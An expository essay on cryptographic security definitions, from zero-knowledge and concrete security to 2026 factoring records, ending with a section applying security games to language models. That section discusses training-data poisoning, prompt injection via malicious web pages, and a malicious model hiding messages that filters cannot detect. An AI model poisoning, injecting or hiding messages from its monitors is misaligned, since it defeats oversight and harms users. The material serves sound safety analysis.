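An interactive proof is zero-knowledge if every efficient verifier V*, honest or not, has an efficient simulator. Given any true statement, but no access to the prover, this algorithm produces a record that is computationally indistinguishable from what V* sees when it interacts with the prover. Anything V* can work out from the interaction, it could therefore have worked out almost as well by running the simulator. Goldwasser and colleagues compare V* to a reporter who is thinking of calling a police officer about a crime, but has no reason to call if the reporter could type up the same interview without doing so.

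V* sees its own coin flips as well as the messages. Suppose the verifier sends x² modulo N for a random x, and the prover returns a random square root. Anyone can fake these messages by picking a root and squaring it, but a verifier that knows x can combine it with the returned root to factor N half the time, as in Rabin's reduction.

The 1989 version of the definition also gives V* an extra input, which represents any information it already had, perhaps from earlier conversations. Goldwasser and colleagues explain that a good definition should let them prove facts that intuitively must be true. Without the extra input, they couldn't prove one such fact, that repeating a zero-knowledge proof polynomially many times reveals nothing.

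### Proving that a graph has a three-colouring

A graph is a set of points, some of which are joined by edges. It is three-colourable if we can give each point one of three colours so that no edge joins two points of the same colour. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, showed how someone with such a colouring can prove that it exists without revealing it. They first describe the protocol with locked boxes:

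1. The prover randomly swaps the three colours, puts each point's new colour in its own locked box, and hands over the boxes.
2. The verifier picks a random edge.
3. The prover hands over the keys to the two boxes at its ends.
4. The verifier opens them and rejects unless they contain two different colours out of the three.

They repeat this with new boxes and a new random swap each time.

If the graph has no three-colouring, then whatever the prover puts in the boxes, at least one of the m edges will fail the check. Each round therefore exposes the prover with probability at least 1/m, and the chance of surviving k rounds is at most

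(1 − 1/m)^k ≤ e^(−k/m).

The smallest example has four points, with an edge between every pair, making six edges. A cheating prover escapes detection in one round with probability at most 5/6, and in 36 rounds with probability at most 0.14%. With 100 edges, the bound is 37% after 100 rounds, about one in 23,000 after 1,000 rounds, and below 10^-43 after 10,000. Goldreich and colleagues use m² rounds for a graph with m edges, which reduces the error to at most e^(-m).

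If the graph has a three-colouring, the verifier sees only two different random colours in each round. It can't combine what it sees in different rounds, because red in one round may be blue in the next.

To run the protocol by exchanging messages, the prover replaces each box with an encryption of the colour. It opens a box by revealing the colour and the random bits it used, so the verifier can repeat the encryption. Each ciphertext has only one decryption, which prevents the prover from changing a colour after seeing the verifier's choice. One-way functions are enough to build a suitable replacement for the boxes.

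The simulator has no colouring, so it guesses which edge V* will choose. It encrypts two different random colours for the ends of that edge and zeros for all the other points, and gives the ciphertexts to V*. If V* chooses the guessed edge, the simulator opens the two colour ciphertexts and keeps the round. Otherwise it resets V* to the start of the round and tries again. Each round takes about m attempts on average. If V* noticeably changed its choice of edge depending on whether the ciphertexts held a real colouring or mostly zeros, it would be breaking the encryption. The full proof uses hybrid arguments across the rounds and the ciphertexts.

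A cheating prover can't use the simulator's method, because it can't reset a real verifier after a wrong guess. The apparent paradox of signature schemes had a similar solution.

Resetting is also the reason the rounds take place one after another. If the prover sent the boxes for all k rounds at once, a simulator would guess all k edges correctly with probability only m^(-k). Goldreich and colleagues discuss the same difficulty in a protocol for proving that two graphs are the same up to relabelling. They could not prove that its parallel version is equally safe. Goldreich and Hugo Krawczyk later showed that, unless the underlying graph problem is easy, no simulator that only runs and resets V* can work for the parallel version.

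Three-colouring is NP-complete, so a prover can translate any true statement in NP into a colourable graph and use this protocol to prove it. NP-completeness was useful here, though it had failed to make knapsack ciphers secure. The protocol also works for mathematical proofs, because checking a formal proof takes time polynomial in its length. *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It* (Blum, 1986) describes how mathematicians could convince others that they have a proof without revealing any of it. Someone convinced this way can't convince a third person by showing them a record of the exchange, because a simulator could have produced it.

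### What counts as knowledge

The simulation definition specifies when a verifier gains no knowledge without defining knowledge itself. Like semantic security, it doesn't require a list of the facts to be protected.

The definition of zero-knowledge doesn't say what it means for a machine to know something, although some protocols depend on this. In a zero-knowledge proof that two graphs are not the same up to relabelling, the verifier first has to show that it knows how it constructed its question. Goldreich and colleagues found that no existing definition of such knowledge was adequate for this, so they proved their protocol secure without one. Under later definitions, a machine knows a solution if an efficient algorithm that can run and reset the machine can extract the solution from it. In the colouring protocol, such an algorithm can keep the prover's boxes fixed, reset the prover after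 each answer and ask about every edge in turn, which reveals all the colours.

The simulation definition also leaves out much of what people ordinarily call knowledge. It doesn't mention belief or justification. The result of any polynomial-time computation doesn't count as knowledge, even if the computation would take the receiver a year. Neither does a report of how a coin landed in another room, because the receiver could have produced an equally random report. Goldwasser and colleagues deliberately studied knowledge about objects that everyone can see, such as a number or a graph, rather than private events.

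The verifier learns that the statement is true, and that fact may itself be sensitive. For example, a zero-knowledge proof that a patient's file contains a certain diagnosis reveals the diagnosis.

### What cryptography gave to complexity theory

Cryptographers in 1976 could already use polynomial time, NP-completeness and reductions, but much of the other theory had yet to be developed. Levin's general theory of average-case hardness for NP problems appeared only in 1984. Blum, Micali and Yao developed pseudorandomness largely for cryptography. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff invented interactive proofs, and László Babai, motivated by problems about groups of matrices, independently invented a version in which the prover sees the verifier's coin flips. Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved that both versions can prove the same statements, though Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff conjectured that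 keeping the coin flips secret matters for zero knowledge.

According to Goldwasser, cryptography gave complexity theory many techniques and research themes. One example is Yao's method for removing randomness from algorithms. An efficient randomised algorithm must behave almost the same on a generator's output as on real coin flips, because otherwise the algorithm would be a test that the generator fails. We can therefore run the algorithm once for each of the 2^k possible k-bit seeds and take the majority answer. If suitable one-way functions exist, k can be as small as n^ε for any fixed ε > 0, so the total time grows more slowly than 2^n. Noam Nisan and Avi Wigderson later used generators that run more slowly than the tests they pass. Such generators are generally useless for encryption but work well for removing randomness.

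Pseudorandom functions also set limits on what algorithms and proofs can do. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant used them to show that some classes of simple functions can't be learned efficiently, even by a learner who chooses which values to see. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich studied a broad family of methods for proving that problems are hard, which they called natural proofs. A natural proof contains a test that separates easy functions from random ones, so it can't succeed against a class that includes pseudorandom functions. This is one explanation for why P versus NP has been so difficult.

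Interactive proofs turned out to be much more powerful than anyone had shown in 1985. The breakthrough came in 1989, when Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Nisan found a protocol for proving how many solutions a logical formula has. Its main idea is to replace logic with arithmetic. For example, "x or y" becomes the polynomial x + y − xy, which is 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. Adding up the polynomial's values over all choices of 0 and 1 for x and y gives the number of solutions, which is 3.

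To prove this, the prover adds up the polynomial over y = 0 and y = 1 only, and sends the result, x + 1. The verifier checks that the values of x + 1 at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 1 and 2, add up to 3. It then picks a random number, say x = 5, and works modulo a prime such as 101. The prover must now show that the remaining sum is 5 + 1 = 6. It sends 5 − 4y, whose values at 0 and 1 are 5 and 1, which add up to 6. The verifier picks y = 7, gets 5 − 28 = −23, and checks that this matches the original polynomial at x = 5 and y = 7, which is 5 + 7 − 35 = −23.

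A prover who claimed there were four solutions would have to send a different polynomial in the first round, such as 2x + 1. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so with probability at least 100/101 the verifier's random x leaves the prover with another false claim to defend. At the end the verifier computes the value itself. With a larger prime, the total chance of error is negligible even for formulas with many variables.

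The protocol can also prove that a formula has no solutions. Most complexity theorists doubt that every such formula has a short written proof of this, so interaction seems to make a difference.

In 1990 Shamir extended the method to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have interactive proofs, and PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It was already known that every problem in IP is also in PSPACE, because a computer with polynomial memory can work out the prover's best possible answers. Shamir proved that every problem in PSPACE is also in IP. One such problem is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a board game that lasts at most polynomially many moves. Goldreich and colleagues report that if one-way functions exist, every statement with an interactive proof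 also has a zero-knowledge one. In that case, a sufficiently powerful prover could convince a polynomial-time verifier that the first player can force a win, without revealing the winning strategy.

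## Hash functions and real key sizes: where asymptotic definitions fall short

The definitions so far cover schemes that exist for every value of the security parameter n, and they guarantee nothing at any particular n. But a bank or a browser uses one function with keys of one length, and its users want to know whether that is safe. The mismatch is most obvious with hash functions.

A hash function compresses a string of any length into a short one. SHA-256, a widely used US government standard, always outputs 256 bits. Signers usually sign the hash of a message instead of the message. If somebody finds a collision, meaning two messages with the same hash, a signature on one is also valid for the other.

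### A program that exists but that nobody can write

SHA-256 fails the obvious definition of collision resistance, which requires that no efficient adversary can find a collision. There are 2^257 strings of 257 bits and only 2^256 possible outputs, so at least two of the strings, X and X′, have the same hash. A program that prints X and X′ is barely longer than the two strings and finishes almost at once. Nobody has published such a pair, but the definition covers every possible program, including those nobody knows how to write.

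Ciphers avoid this problem because the challenger draws a random key that the adversary's program can't contain in advance. SHA-256 has no key, so the problem applies to it and to claims about any other single fixed object, including a trained AI model.

Ivan Damgård's 1987 definition therefore replaces the single function with a large family. The challenger picks a member at random and announces it, and the adversary must find a collision in that one. A program with one colliding pair built in will then usually fail. But Rogaway (2007) objects in *Formalizing Human Ignorance* that nobody drew the real functions at random. SHA-1, an older standard, starts from a constant that one could regard as its key. That constant begins 67452301 EFCDAB89, which is the hexadecimal digits 0 to F in order with the bytes of each half reversed. For Rogaway, a hash function is collision-resistant because people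 can't find a collision, even though a program could easily print one.

A theory of what people know seems impossible to write down. Rogaway's solution leaves the hash function alone and changes the form of the theorems. Cryptographers usually state a reduction like this:

- If an efficient forger exists, then an efficient collision finder exists.

For SHA-256 this is true but empty, because a collision finder exists anyway. Rogaway states it like this instead:

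- If you know an efficient forger, then you know an efficient collision finder.

To prove the second version, one has to write out the collision finder explicitly, with the forger as a subroutine. Suppose A forges signatures in a scheme that hashes each message and then signs the hash. The collision finder C generates its own pair of keys, runs A and signs whatever A requests. When A forges a signature on a new message, C checks whether that message has the same hash as one it signed earlier. If so, C has a collision. If not, A has produced a signature on a new hash value, which breaks the underlying signature scheme. A second program, B, exploits this case by passing the hashes of A's requests to the real signer. Every successful forgery falls into one of these two cases, so

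(success of A) ≤ (success of B) + (success of C).

If A succeeds 10% of the time, then B or C succeeds at least 5% of the time, and neither takes much longer than A. Douglas Stinson had earlier stated theorems about fixed hash functions in a similar way.

A theorem of this kind is useful even if the underlying problem turns out to be easy. Rogaway points out that if people take 100 years to learn how to factor large numbers, signatures with an explicit reduction from factoring are safe from forgery for those 100 years. The theorem can't show that a given hash function is good. By 2007 researchers had already successfully attacked SHA-1 and several related functions, and Rogaway doesn't explain how to recognise functions that will do better.

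### Security in numbers

Rogaway's theorems contain no security parameter. They belong to concrete security, which Bellare and Rogaway developed with several colleagues in the 1990s. For a given key length, a concrete theorem bounds the success probability ε of every adversary that runs for at most t steps, without classifying the scheme as "secure". In Rogaway's account, a hash function is good to the extent that reasonable adversaries have only a small chance of finding a collision, and the theory works without defining "reasonable" or "small". This approach replaces two of the four ingredients of a security definition, the class of adversaries and the threshold of failure, with numbers that users choose. The winning condition and the base assumptions stay the same.

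Cryptographers often combine t and ε into one number. A scheme has k bits of security if t/ε is at least 2^k for every attack. For example, an adversary who guesses a 128-bit key in one step has t = 1 and ε = 2^-128, so t/ε is 2^128.

RSA signatures show how a reduction changes this number. A signature on a message m is a number s for which s^e leaves the remainder h(m) on division by N, where h is a hash function and e is part of the public key. We call s an e-th root of h(m). The base assumption is that nobody can find the e-th root of a random number y without knowing the factors of N. The proof treats h as a perfectly random function, so the reduction can choose the hash values as long as they look random.

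For most messages the reduction picks a random x and sets the hash to x^e, so that it knows the signature, x. With a small probability p it sets the hash to y × x^e instead. It can't sign such a message, but if the forger does, dividing the signature by x gives the root of y. The reduction therefore succeeds if all q messages that the forger asks it to sign are of the usual kind and the forged one is not. The probability of this is

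p(1 − p)^q,

which is largest at p = 1/(q + 1), where it is about 1/(2.7q). If the forger sees 400 million signatures, this is about 2^-30. Jean-Sébastien Coron published this version of the argument in 2000. In Bellare and Rogaway's original proof, the loss grew with the number of hash values the forger computes, which could easily be 2^60.

Suppose finding roots modulo N has 128 bits of security. A forger with t/ε below 2^98 would give a root finder with t/ε below 2^128, which contradicts the assumption, so the theorem guarantees 98 bits of security for the signatures. At Rosulek's prices, 2^98 processor cycles would still cost about a quadrillion dollars. But if finding roots had only 80 bits of security, the theorem would guarantee only 50 bits for the signatures, and 2^50 cycles cost about as much as a cup of coffee.

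A signer who wants a guarantee of 128 bits needs an N for which finding roots has 158 bits of security. The fastest published factoring method for such numbers, the number field sieve, takes time roughly proportional to

e^(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

By this estimate, the signer has to lengthen N from about 3,000 bits to about 5,000. Since signing time grows roughly with the cube of the length, every signature would take more than four times as long. This slowdown doesn't matter in the asymptotic theory, because the loss is only polynomial.

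### Koblitz and Menezes against Goldreich

The figure of 98 bits is a lower bound. Nobody has published a forger 2^30 times faster than finding roots, so the loss may come from the proof rather than the scheme. Koblitz and Menezes made this one of their main examples in *Another Look at "Provable Security"*. They observed that forging these signatures is as hard as a variant of the root problem, in which the solver receives many random numbers, may ask for the roots of some, and must find the root of another. They saw no reason to think that being given those roots makes the problem easier in practice.

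Jonathan Katz and Nan Wang had found a way to avoid nearly all of the loss by adding one bit. The signer chooses a random bit for each message, attaches it before hashing, and uses the same bit whenever that message is signed again. Each message now has two possible hash values. The reduction sets one to x^e, which it can sign, and the other to y × x^e. The forger can't tell which of the two the signer would have used for a new message, so half of all forgeries reveal the root of y. The loss falls from 2^30 to 2, and the guarantee rises from 98 bits to 127. Koblitz and Menezes did not believe that the extra bit made the signatures any safer in practice. They concluded that the theorem-and-proof method of mathematics is often of limited relevance to cryptography.

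Goldreich (2006), in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, called these claims "utterly wrong". Koblitz and Menezes trusted the scheme without the bit because it resembles the scheme with the bit, although the known proof for the latter depends on that bit. Resemblance is a poor guide to difficulty; factoring whole numbers seems hard, for example, but there are efficient methods for factoring polynomials. Goldreich would not have objected if they had only conjectured that the scheme without the bit is secure.

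Goldreich argues more broadly that cryptographers need proofs more than other scientists do. An adversary acts after the designer has finished and looks for situations the designer didn't expect, so intuition about typical situations helps little. Intuition is more reliable for simple assumptions than for complicated schemes. When zero-knowledge proofs were new, researchers doubted that any existed for hard problems, and the reason to believe in them is still a proof that assumes one-way functions exist.

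The two sides disagree less about the losses in reductions than their tone suggests. Goldreich calls polynomial time a convenient convention that is "inessential to the theory of cryptography", and regrets that theorists often ignore how much a reduction loses. Goldreich also wanted cryptographers to abolish proofs that treat the hash function as perfectly random, because people mistake them for evidence about real schemes. The proofs with and without the extra bit both treat it that way, so by Goldreich's standard neither 98 nor 127 bits is a guarantee for signatures that use a real hash function.

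The losses in some reductions do correspond to real attacks. Menezes, with Sanjit Chatterjee and Palash Sarkar, gave an example in *Another Look at Tightness* (2011) involving message authentication codes, which let two people who share a key attach a short tag to each message to show that nobody has altered it. Suppose a billion pairs of people, about 2^30, each use their own 128-bit key. The obvious way to reduce an attack on any one of these pairs to an attack on a particular pair is to guess which pair the adversary will break. The guess is right with probability 2^-30, so the reduction guarantees only 98 bits of security. An adversary can get the tag of the same message from every pair, store all the tags, and then try one key after another. Each key tried matches one of the stored tags with probability about 2^30 × 2^-128, so about 2^98 tries are enough to find somebody's key.

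Koblitz and Menezes are therefore right that an asymptotic theorem can't justify a key length, but this example undermines the assumption that a reduction's losses are generally harmless. A user who chooses a key as if the reduction lost nothing is relying on an extra conjecture, and Goldreich is right that they should state that conjecture.

### Attackers with free precomputation

Concrete security has its own version of the SHA-256 problem, because a claim about all programs with at most t steps includes programs with any built-in data that fits. In the asymptotic theory, a uniform adversary is a single program that has to work for every n. It can't contain a collision for every output length, so Rogaway's approach allows the usual kind of definition even for hash functions without keys, provided that the output length varies. Theorists often prefer a stronger definition that also covers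 non-uniform adversaries, which may use a different program for each n, even if nobody can find these programs. Once the key length is fixed, the distinction between uniform and non-uniform adversaries disappears.

Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange showed in *Non-uniform Cracks in the Concrete* (2013) how much this matters for common ciphers. One of their examples is P-256, a standard curve in elliptic-curve cryptography. The curve has about 2^256 points, and any two of them can be combined by a rule that behaves like multiplication. The secret key is a number x and the public key is the point g^x, for a fixed point g. The best attack Bernstein and Lange knew of took about 2^128 steps, so cryptographers credited P-256 with 128 bits of security.

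Now suppose the adversary's program contains a large table, built from walks through the group. Each walk starts at a known power of g and repeatedly multiplies by other known powers. Because the current point alone determines the next step, two walks that meet stay together from then on. The table stores the endpoints of 2^85 walks of 2^85 steps each, which together visit up to 2^170 points, or one in every 2^86. To attack a public key g^x, the adversary starts a new walk there. If the walks behave like random ones, the new walk has a good chance of meeting an old one within about 2^85 steps. It then leads to a stored endpoint, and comparing the two routes there reveals x.

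Preparing the table takes about 2^170 steps, which nobody will ever manage. But the finished program exists mathematically and takes only about 2^85 steps, so the claim that every attack on P-256 takes about 2^128 steps is false. Users of P-256 are in no danger from this, but any theorem that assumes the claim has a false premise.

One repair Bernstein and Lange considered is to measure an attack by the hardware it uses multiplied by the time it takes. An attack that needs 2^85 units of memory for 2^85 steps then measures 2^170, which is more than the ordinary attack. Rogaway's explicit reductions are another repair, because a reduction can only be applied to a program that someone actually has.

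### The factoring records of 2026

Key lengths also depend on how fast people can carry out known attacks. For more than six years, the largest number factored in the public RSA challenge had 829 bits. Eric Lu factored one of 862 bits on September 3, 2026. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored one of 896 bits on September 19. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) lists the two prime factors, which anyone can check by multiplying them.

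Weis used the AI model Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs). Eisele (2026) reports in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that the computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. According to the monitoring website *Is RSA broken?* (2026), the year's records came from faster engineering rather than new mathematics.

By the formula for the number field sieve, an 896-bit number is between six and seven times as hard to factor as an 829-bit one. A 1,024-bit number is about 30 times as hard as the 896-bit one, and would take some 900 GPU-years at Weis's rate. Weis therefore warned that many organisations with large numbers of GPUs could now break 1,024-bit keys. For 2,048 bits, the length in common use, *Is RSA broken?* puts the difficulty at about 35 billion times that of 896 bits, or a trillion GPU-years.

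A factoring record of this kind cannot refute the assumption that factoring is asymptotically hard, because that assumption allows every number up to some unspecified length to be easy to factor. The advice about key lengths changed in September, but the definition of a one-way function and the reductions from factoring stayed the same.

The reverse happened in November, when Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. NIST, the US standards agency, has based several new standards on such problems because quantum computers could break RSA. The algorithm's running time grows roughly like n^(log n), faster than any polynomial but far slower than 2^n. In asymptotic terms this is a major advance. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers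 who review such discoveries, found that it has no practical effect so far. Even for the shortest keys in these standards, the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, and older attacks take much less computation.

The algorithm's advantage appears as n, the size of each component of a key, grows. But the NIST standards fix n at 256 and reach higher security levels by adding components, so the formula describes a way of lengthening keys that the standards don't use.

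All these estimates assume that the best methods are public. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that both had found weaknesses in the mathematics of some cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They did not name the affected systems, but said that NIST's new standards were not among them. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post by Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been told more. Prince advised people to assume that the problem affects anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves. The estimate of a trillion GPU-years for a 2,048-bit key therefore holds only for published methods.

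These discoveries also show a limit of Rogaway's approach. A theorem of the form "if you know a forger, you know how to factor" protects users only from people who can't factor, and users may not know who can factor.

### How much depends on polynomial time

Goldwasser remarks that all the security definitions, though not necessarily all the proofs, still make sense if "easy" and "hard" are defined differently, for example as linear time and quadratic time.

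Ralph Merkle proposed a scheme with this gap in the 1970s, before the knapsack cipher. To agree on a key with Alice over a public line, Bob sends n puzzles, each of which takes about n steps to solve and contains a serial number and a secret key. Alice picks one at random, solves it and announces its serial number. Bob looks up the matching key, and the two now share a secret after about n steps each. An eavesdropper doesn't know which puzzle contains that serial number and has to solve about half of them, which takes about n²/2 steps. With n = 2^30, Alice and Bob need about a billion steps each and the eavesdropper about 2^59. If each step is one processor cycle, the eavesdropper's computation costs about as much as 500 cups of coffee. The definition applies here, but the scheme it describes protects only secrets worth less than that to an eavesdropper.

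Proofs are harder to transfer to concrete security. Many reductions in cryptography run the attack n times or more. If "easy" meant linear time, n runs of an easy attack could take quadratic time, which would count as hard, so the reduction would not contradict the assumption that the underlying problem is hard. Polynomial time avoids this problem because polynomially many runs of a polynomial-time attack still take polynomial time. In concrete security, the theorem has to state the resources used, as Rogaway's theorems do by counting every signature request and every bit hashed.

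Goldreich calls the asymptotic convention inessential but also thinks it is indispensable for exploring new territory. The pseudorandom generator of Håstad and colleagues supports this. Its seed is a petabyte long, so a concrete theorem about it would have been useless to any user. They could still prove that a construction exists because the asymptotic theory ignores such sizes.

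## A security game for language models and its undefined winning condition

Concrete security does not change the winning condition, because what counts as a forgery does not depend on key length. Villa and colleagues applied the security game to AI in March 2026. They could borrow the game, the efficient adversary and the method of reduction from cryptography, but they had no existing source for a winning condition.

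### Learning, inference and two games

They describe an AI system as two procedures. LEARN produces a model from data in several rounds. A language model, for example, trains first on a huge body of text, then on labelled examples, then on ranked answers. INFER takes a prompt, a context and the model, and returns a result. The context is whatever else the model receives, such as the developer's standing instructions, retrieved documents or the output of a tool. The result can be text or, for an agent, a program to run. An agent asked to summarise a user's unread emails might return a program that fetches the emails and calls INFER again on their text.

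A predicate φ(prompt, context, result) is true if the result is correct, useful and harmless, and false otherwise. A result can have some of these qualities without the others. For example, someone who asks about their next meeting and is told that it is the one after their current meeting gets a correct but useless answer.

The completeness game measures how the system behaves when nobody attacks it:

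1. The challenger trains a model by running LEARN on data nobody has tampered with.
2. An efficient algorithm B, which does not see the model, chooses a prompt and a context.
3. The challenger runs INFER, and the system passes if φ is true of the result.

The system is p-complete if it passes with probability at least p for every efficient B.

In the security game, an adversary chooses the prompt and wins if φ is false. The adversary may also have any combination of four other powers: inspecting the finished model, querying it, tampering with the training data, and inserting text into the context, as a malicious web page does when an agent reads it. Some wins are too trivial to count. For example, an adversary could use the training data to teach the model that elephants can fly, and then ask whether they can. A second predicate, ψ, marks such wins so that they can be excluded, much as the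 signature game excludes messages that the signer has already signed.

The adversary's advantage is

Adv = Pr[the adversary wins] − (1 − p).

Suppose a system is 97% complete, so that it may fail 3% of the time without any attack. An adversary who makes it fail 10% of the time has an advantage of 7%. The system is ε-secure if no efficient adversary has an advantage above ε.

### Theorems that hold for any φ

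When φ has an exact meaning, the framework gives theorems of a familiar kind. Suppose a developer wants to keep every training example confidential. In the corresponding game, the adversary supplies all but one of n examples and two candidates for the last. The challenger trains a model with one of the candidates, and the adversary inspects the model and guesses which. Now let the examples be pictures labelled "cat" or "dog", and let φ be true when the model labels a new picture correctly. Villa and colleagues use a hybrid argument that switches the training labels one at a time until all of them are wrong. If LEARN treats the two words alike, a model trained on the wrong labels is wrong as often as one trained on the right labels is right. But if no adversary has an advantage above ε, each switch can change the model's behaviour only slightly, and adding up the n changes shows that the model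 is right with probability at most

1/2 + nε.

With 1,000 pictures and ε = 0.0001, that is 60%. If ε is negligible, as it must be for encryption, the model does barely better than chance. Requiring a negligible ε is therefore useless for training data, which the model is supposed to learn from.

Their main theorem builds a system from two components. A "creative" component proposes an answer and aims to be helpful. A "boring" component only decides whether the proposal is harmless. If it accepts, the user receives the answer, and otherwise the user receives an empty one. The combination fails only if one of the components fails, so if they are p₁-complete and p₂-complete, the combination is p-complete for

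p ≥ p₁ + p₂ − 1.

Failure rates can be added in the same way under attack. If each of two components fails 1% of the time by itself and an adversary can add at most 1% to each, the combination fails at most 4% of the time. The bound is weak for poor components. If two components are each 60% complete, it guarantees only that the combination is at least 20% complete.

The sketched proof omits one case. Suppose someone asks for a poison recipe, the first component writes a helpful one, and the second rightly rejects it. Both components have worked correctly, but the user gets an empty answer, so the bound holds only if φ counts that answer as valid. However, φ shouldn't accept every empty answer, because a system that never answers would then be perfectly complete and perfectly secure. It shouldn't reject every empty answer either, because B could multiply two large random primes and ask for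 the factors, and if factoring is hard, every efficient system would almost always fail.

### Undefined and uncomputable conditions

Anyone with the public key and the list of signed messages can recognise a forged signature. But the challenger in the AI game has to evaluate φ, which Villa and colleagues write is not implementable. They also write that neither correctness nor usefulness can be defined algorithmically for systems with many purposes, which is a separate problem.

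A condition can be defined exactly even if no algorithm can compute it, as with Kolmogorov complexity. Security definitions can still include uncomputable functions. Semantic security covers even uncomputable functions of the message, because the probability of a correct guess is still well defined. A condition may also be easy for one party to compute and hard for another. Villa and colleagues discuss an impossibility theorem about filters in which a malicious model's answers contain a hidden message that the judge of harm can read but no efficient filter can detect.

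The other problem is that nobody has defined the winning condition, as with φ for a general-purpose assistant. The probability that the adversary wins is then undefined, rather than just unknown. The theorem about two components holds for every φ, but it doesn't help anyone choose one. Villa and colleagues accept that institutions will choose differently, and that if a developer wants a model to say that elephants can fly, that answer counts as aligned.

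Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, divides the difficulty into three parts: deciding what the target should be, finding out what people want and what an action will cause, and keeping up with a target that changes, perhaps because AI systems change it. A security game needs a winning condition that stays fixed while the adversary plays. Großmann warns that people can call almost any harm "unintended" unless they fix the intention before they see the outcome. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also finds fundamental limitations in specifying what a system should do, whether for one group of people or for several.

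A narrower question can yield an exact condition. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) asked whether an AI can help people with good intentions without also helping people with bad ones. They studied games between a defender and an attacker in which one player's gain is the other's loss, because "helpful" and "harmful" are easier to define precisely in such games. Advice is maximally helpful if it always lets the defender compute an optimal strategy, and maximally harmful if it always lets the attacker do so. In almost all of these games, anyone who has the defender's optimal strategy can find the attacker's by solving a set of linear equations. So if the AI can't tell who is asking, and the attacker can compute at least as much as the defender, maximally helpful advice is also maximally harmful. The proof is short once the terms are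 defined, but the result applies to real requests only as far as they resemble such games.

### Could anyone show that the claim is false?

In 2003 Naor, in *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges*, sorted assumptions by how easily someone could demonstrate that they are false. Naor imagines a public contest. The assumption is that no algorithm running for t steps succeeds with probability above ε on instances of size n, and the organisers publish a challenge that people can solve if the assumption is false. There are three classes:

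- An assumption is efficiently falsifiable if the organisers can write the challenge and check a solution in time polynomial in n and log(1/ε). The hardness of factoring belongs here.
- It is falsifiable if this work may grow with 1/ε instead. The assumption behind RSA belongs here. For ε = 2^-40, log(1/ε) is 40 and 1/ε is about a trillion.
- It is somewhat falsifiable if the organisers may also have to run the contestant's program themselves. The claim that a signature scheme is unforgeable belongs here, because a forger chooses its requests as it goes along and somebody has to answer them.

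Some assumptions, such as the claim that a proof is zero-knowledge, fit none of the classes because it is unclear whether the adversary has won. A contestant may present a verifier that seems to extract knowledge, but the organisers can't easily show that no simulator exists for it.

The claim that a language model is secure for an undefined φ also falls outside all three classes, for a simpler reason. The organisers can run the contestant's attack and read the prompt, the context and the result, but they have no rule for deciding who won. In practice, researchers run a fixed set of hostile prompts and count the harmful responses, often by searching each response for a keyword. This makes the claim testable, but only by replacing φ with another condition. A panel of human judges would be a better replacement, but the claim would then be about what the panel approves.

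Naor considers a security proof interesting when it derives a claim that is hard to falsify from one that is easy to falsify. The two-component theorem derives the security of the whole system from the security of its parts, and a claim that a part is harmless in general is no easier to test than the claim about the whole. The theorem is more useful when one part has a job that can be checked. Progent, a tool that Villa and colleagues review, lets an agent call only the external programs that a set of written rules allows, and a computer can check every call against the rules. But the rules don't cover harmful text, and the people who write them make mistakes. So the framework has reductions but no base assumption comparable to the hardness of factoring.

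A deployed model is also one fixed object, like SHA-256, so if any prompt makes it fail, a short program that prints this prompt is an efficient adversary. Villa and colleagues partly avoid this by having the challenger train a new model in each game, so that the randomness of training serves partly as a key. But their definition has no security parameter, so it is unclear what an adversary's running time should be polynomial in. A developer also can't get a larger safety margin by doubling such a parameter, as the user of a cipher can by doubling the key length. Model size can't take the place of key length, because no theorem shows that larger models are harder to attack. These objections don't affect the two-component theorem, because its proof shows how to turn any attack on the combination into attacks on the components.

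### Theorems against certification

Several recent papers prove that even if somebody supplied an exact φ, no general method could certify that a system always satisfies it. The basic argument is Alan Turing's. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) assume a computable "judge" that approves or rejects each output, and suppose that a verifier V can decide for every program whether the judge would approve all its outputs. They construct a program that runs V on its own code. The program produces an output the judge rejects if V classifies it as aligned, and only approved outputs if V classifies it as misaligned. V is wrong either way, so no such verifier exists.

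Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that no verifier can have three desirable properties at once when alignment covers an unlimited range of inputs. The verifier should be sound (it never certifies a misaligned system), complete (it certifies every aligned one), and able to run in polynomial time. Part of the argument uses known hardness results. Checking even simple properties of ordinary neural networks is NP-complete, so a sound and complete verifier cannot always run in polynomial time if P ≠ NP.

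The other part concerns testing. Suppose a system takes an input between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the input is above a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Two systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those numbers. A verifier that tests no input in that gap gets the same outputs from both and must give them the same verdict, so it either certifies the misaligned system or rejects the aligned one.

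This is a sound argument against relying on tests alone. But a verifier that can read θ only has to compare it with 0.05, and developers can read their models' parameters. Agarwal also mentions sorting programs, which people can prove correct for all of the infinitely many possible lists, so an unlimited range of inputs doesn't by itself rule out a proof.

The theorems rule out a single verification method that works for all systems. Großmann notes that these are worst-case results and don't imply that every restricted system is hard to verify. Special cases of a hard problem may be easy, as the knapsack ciphers showed, and such cases would help anyone who wants to verify AI systems.

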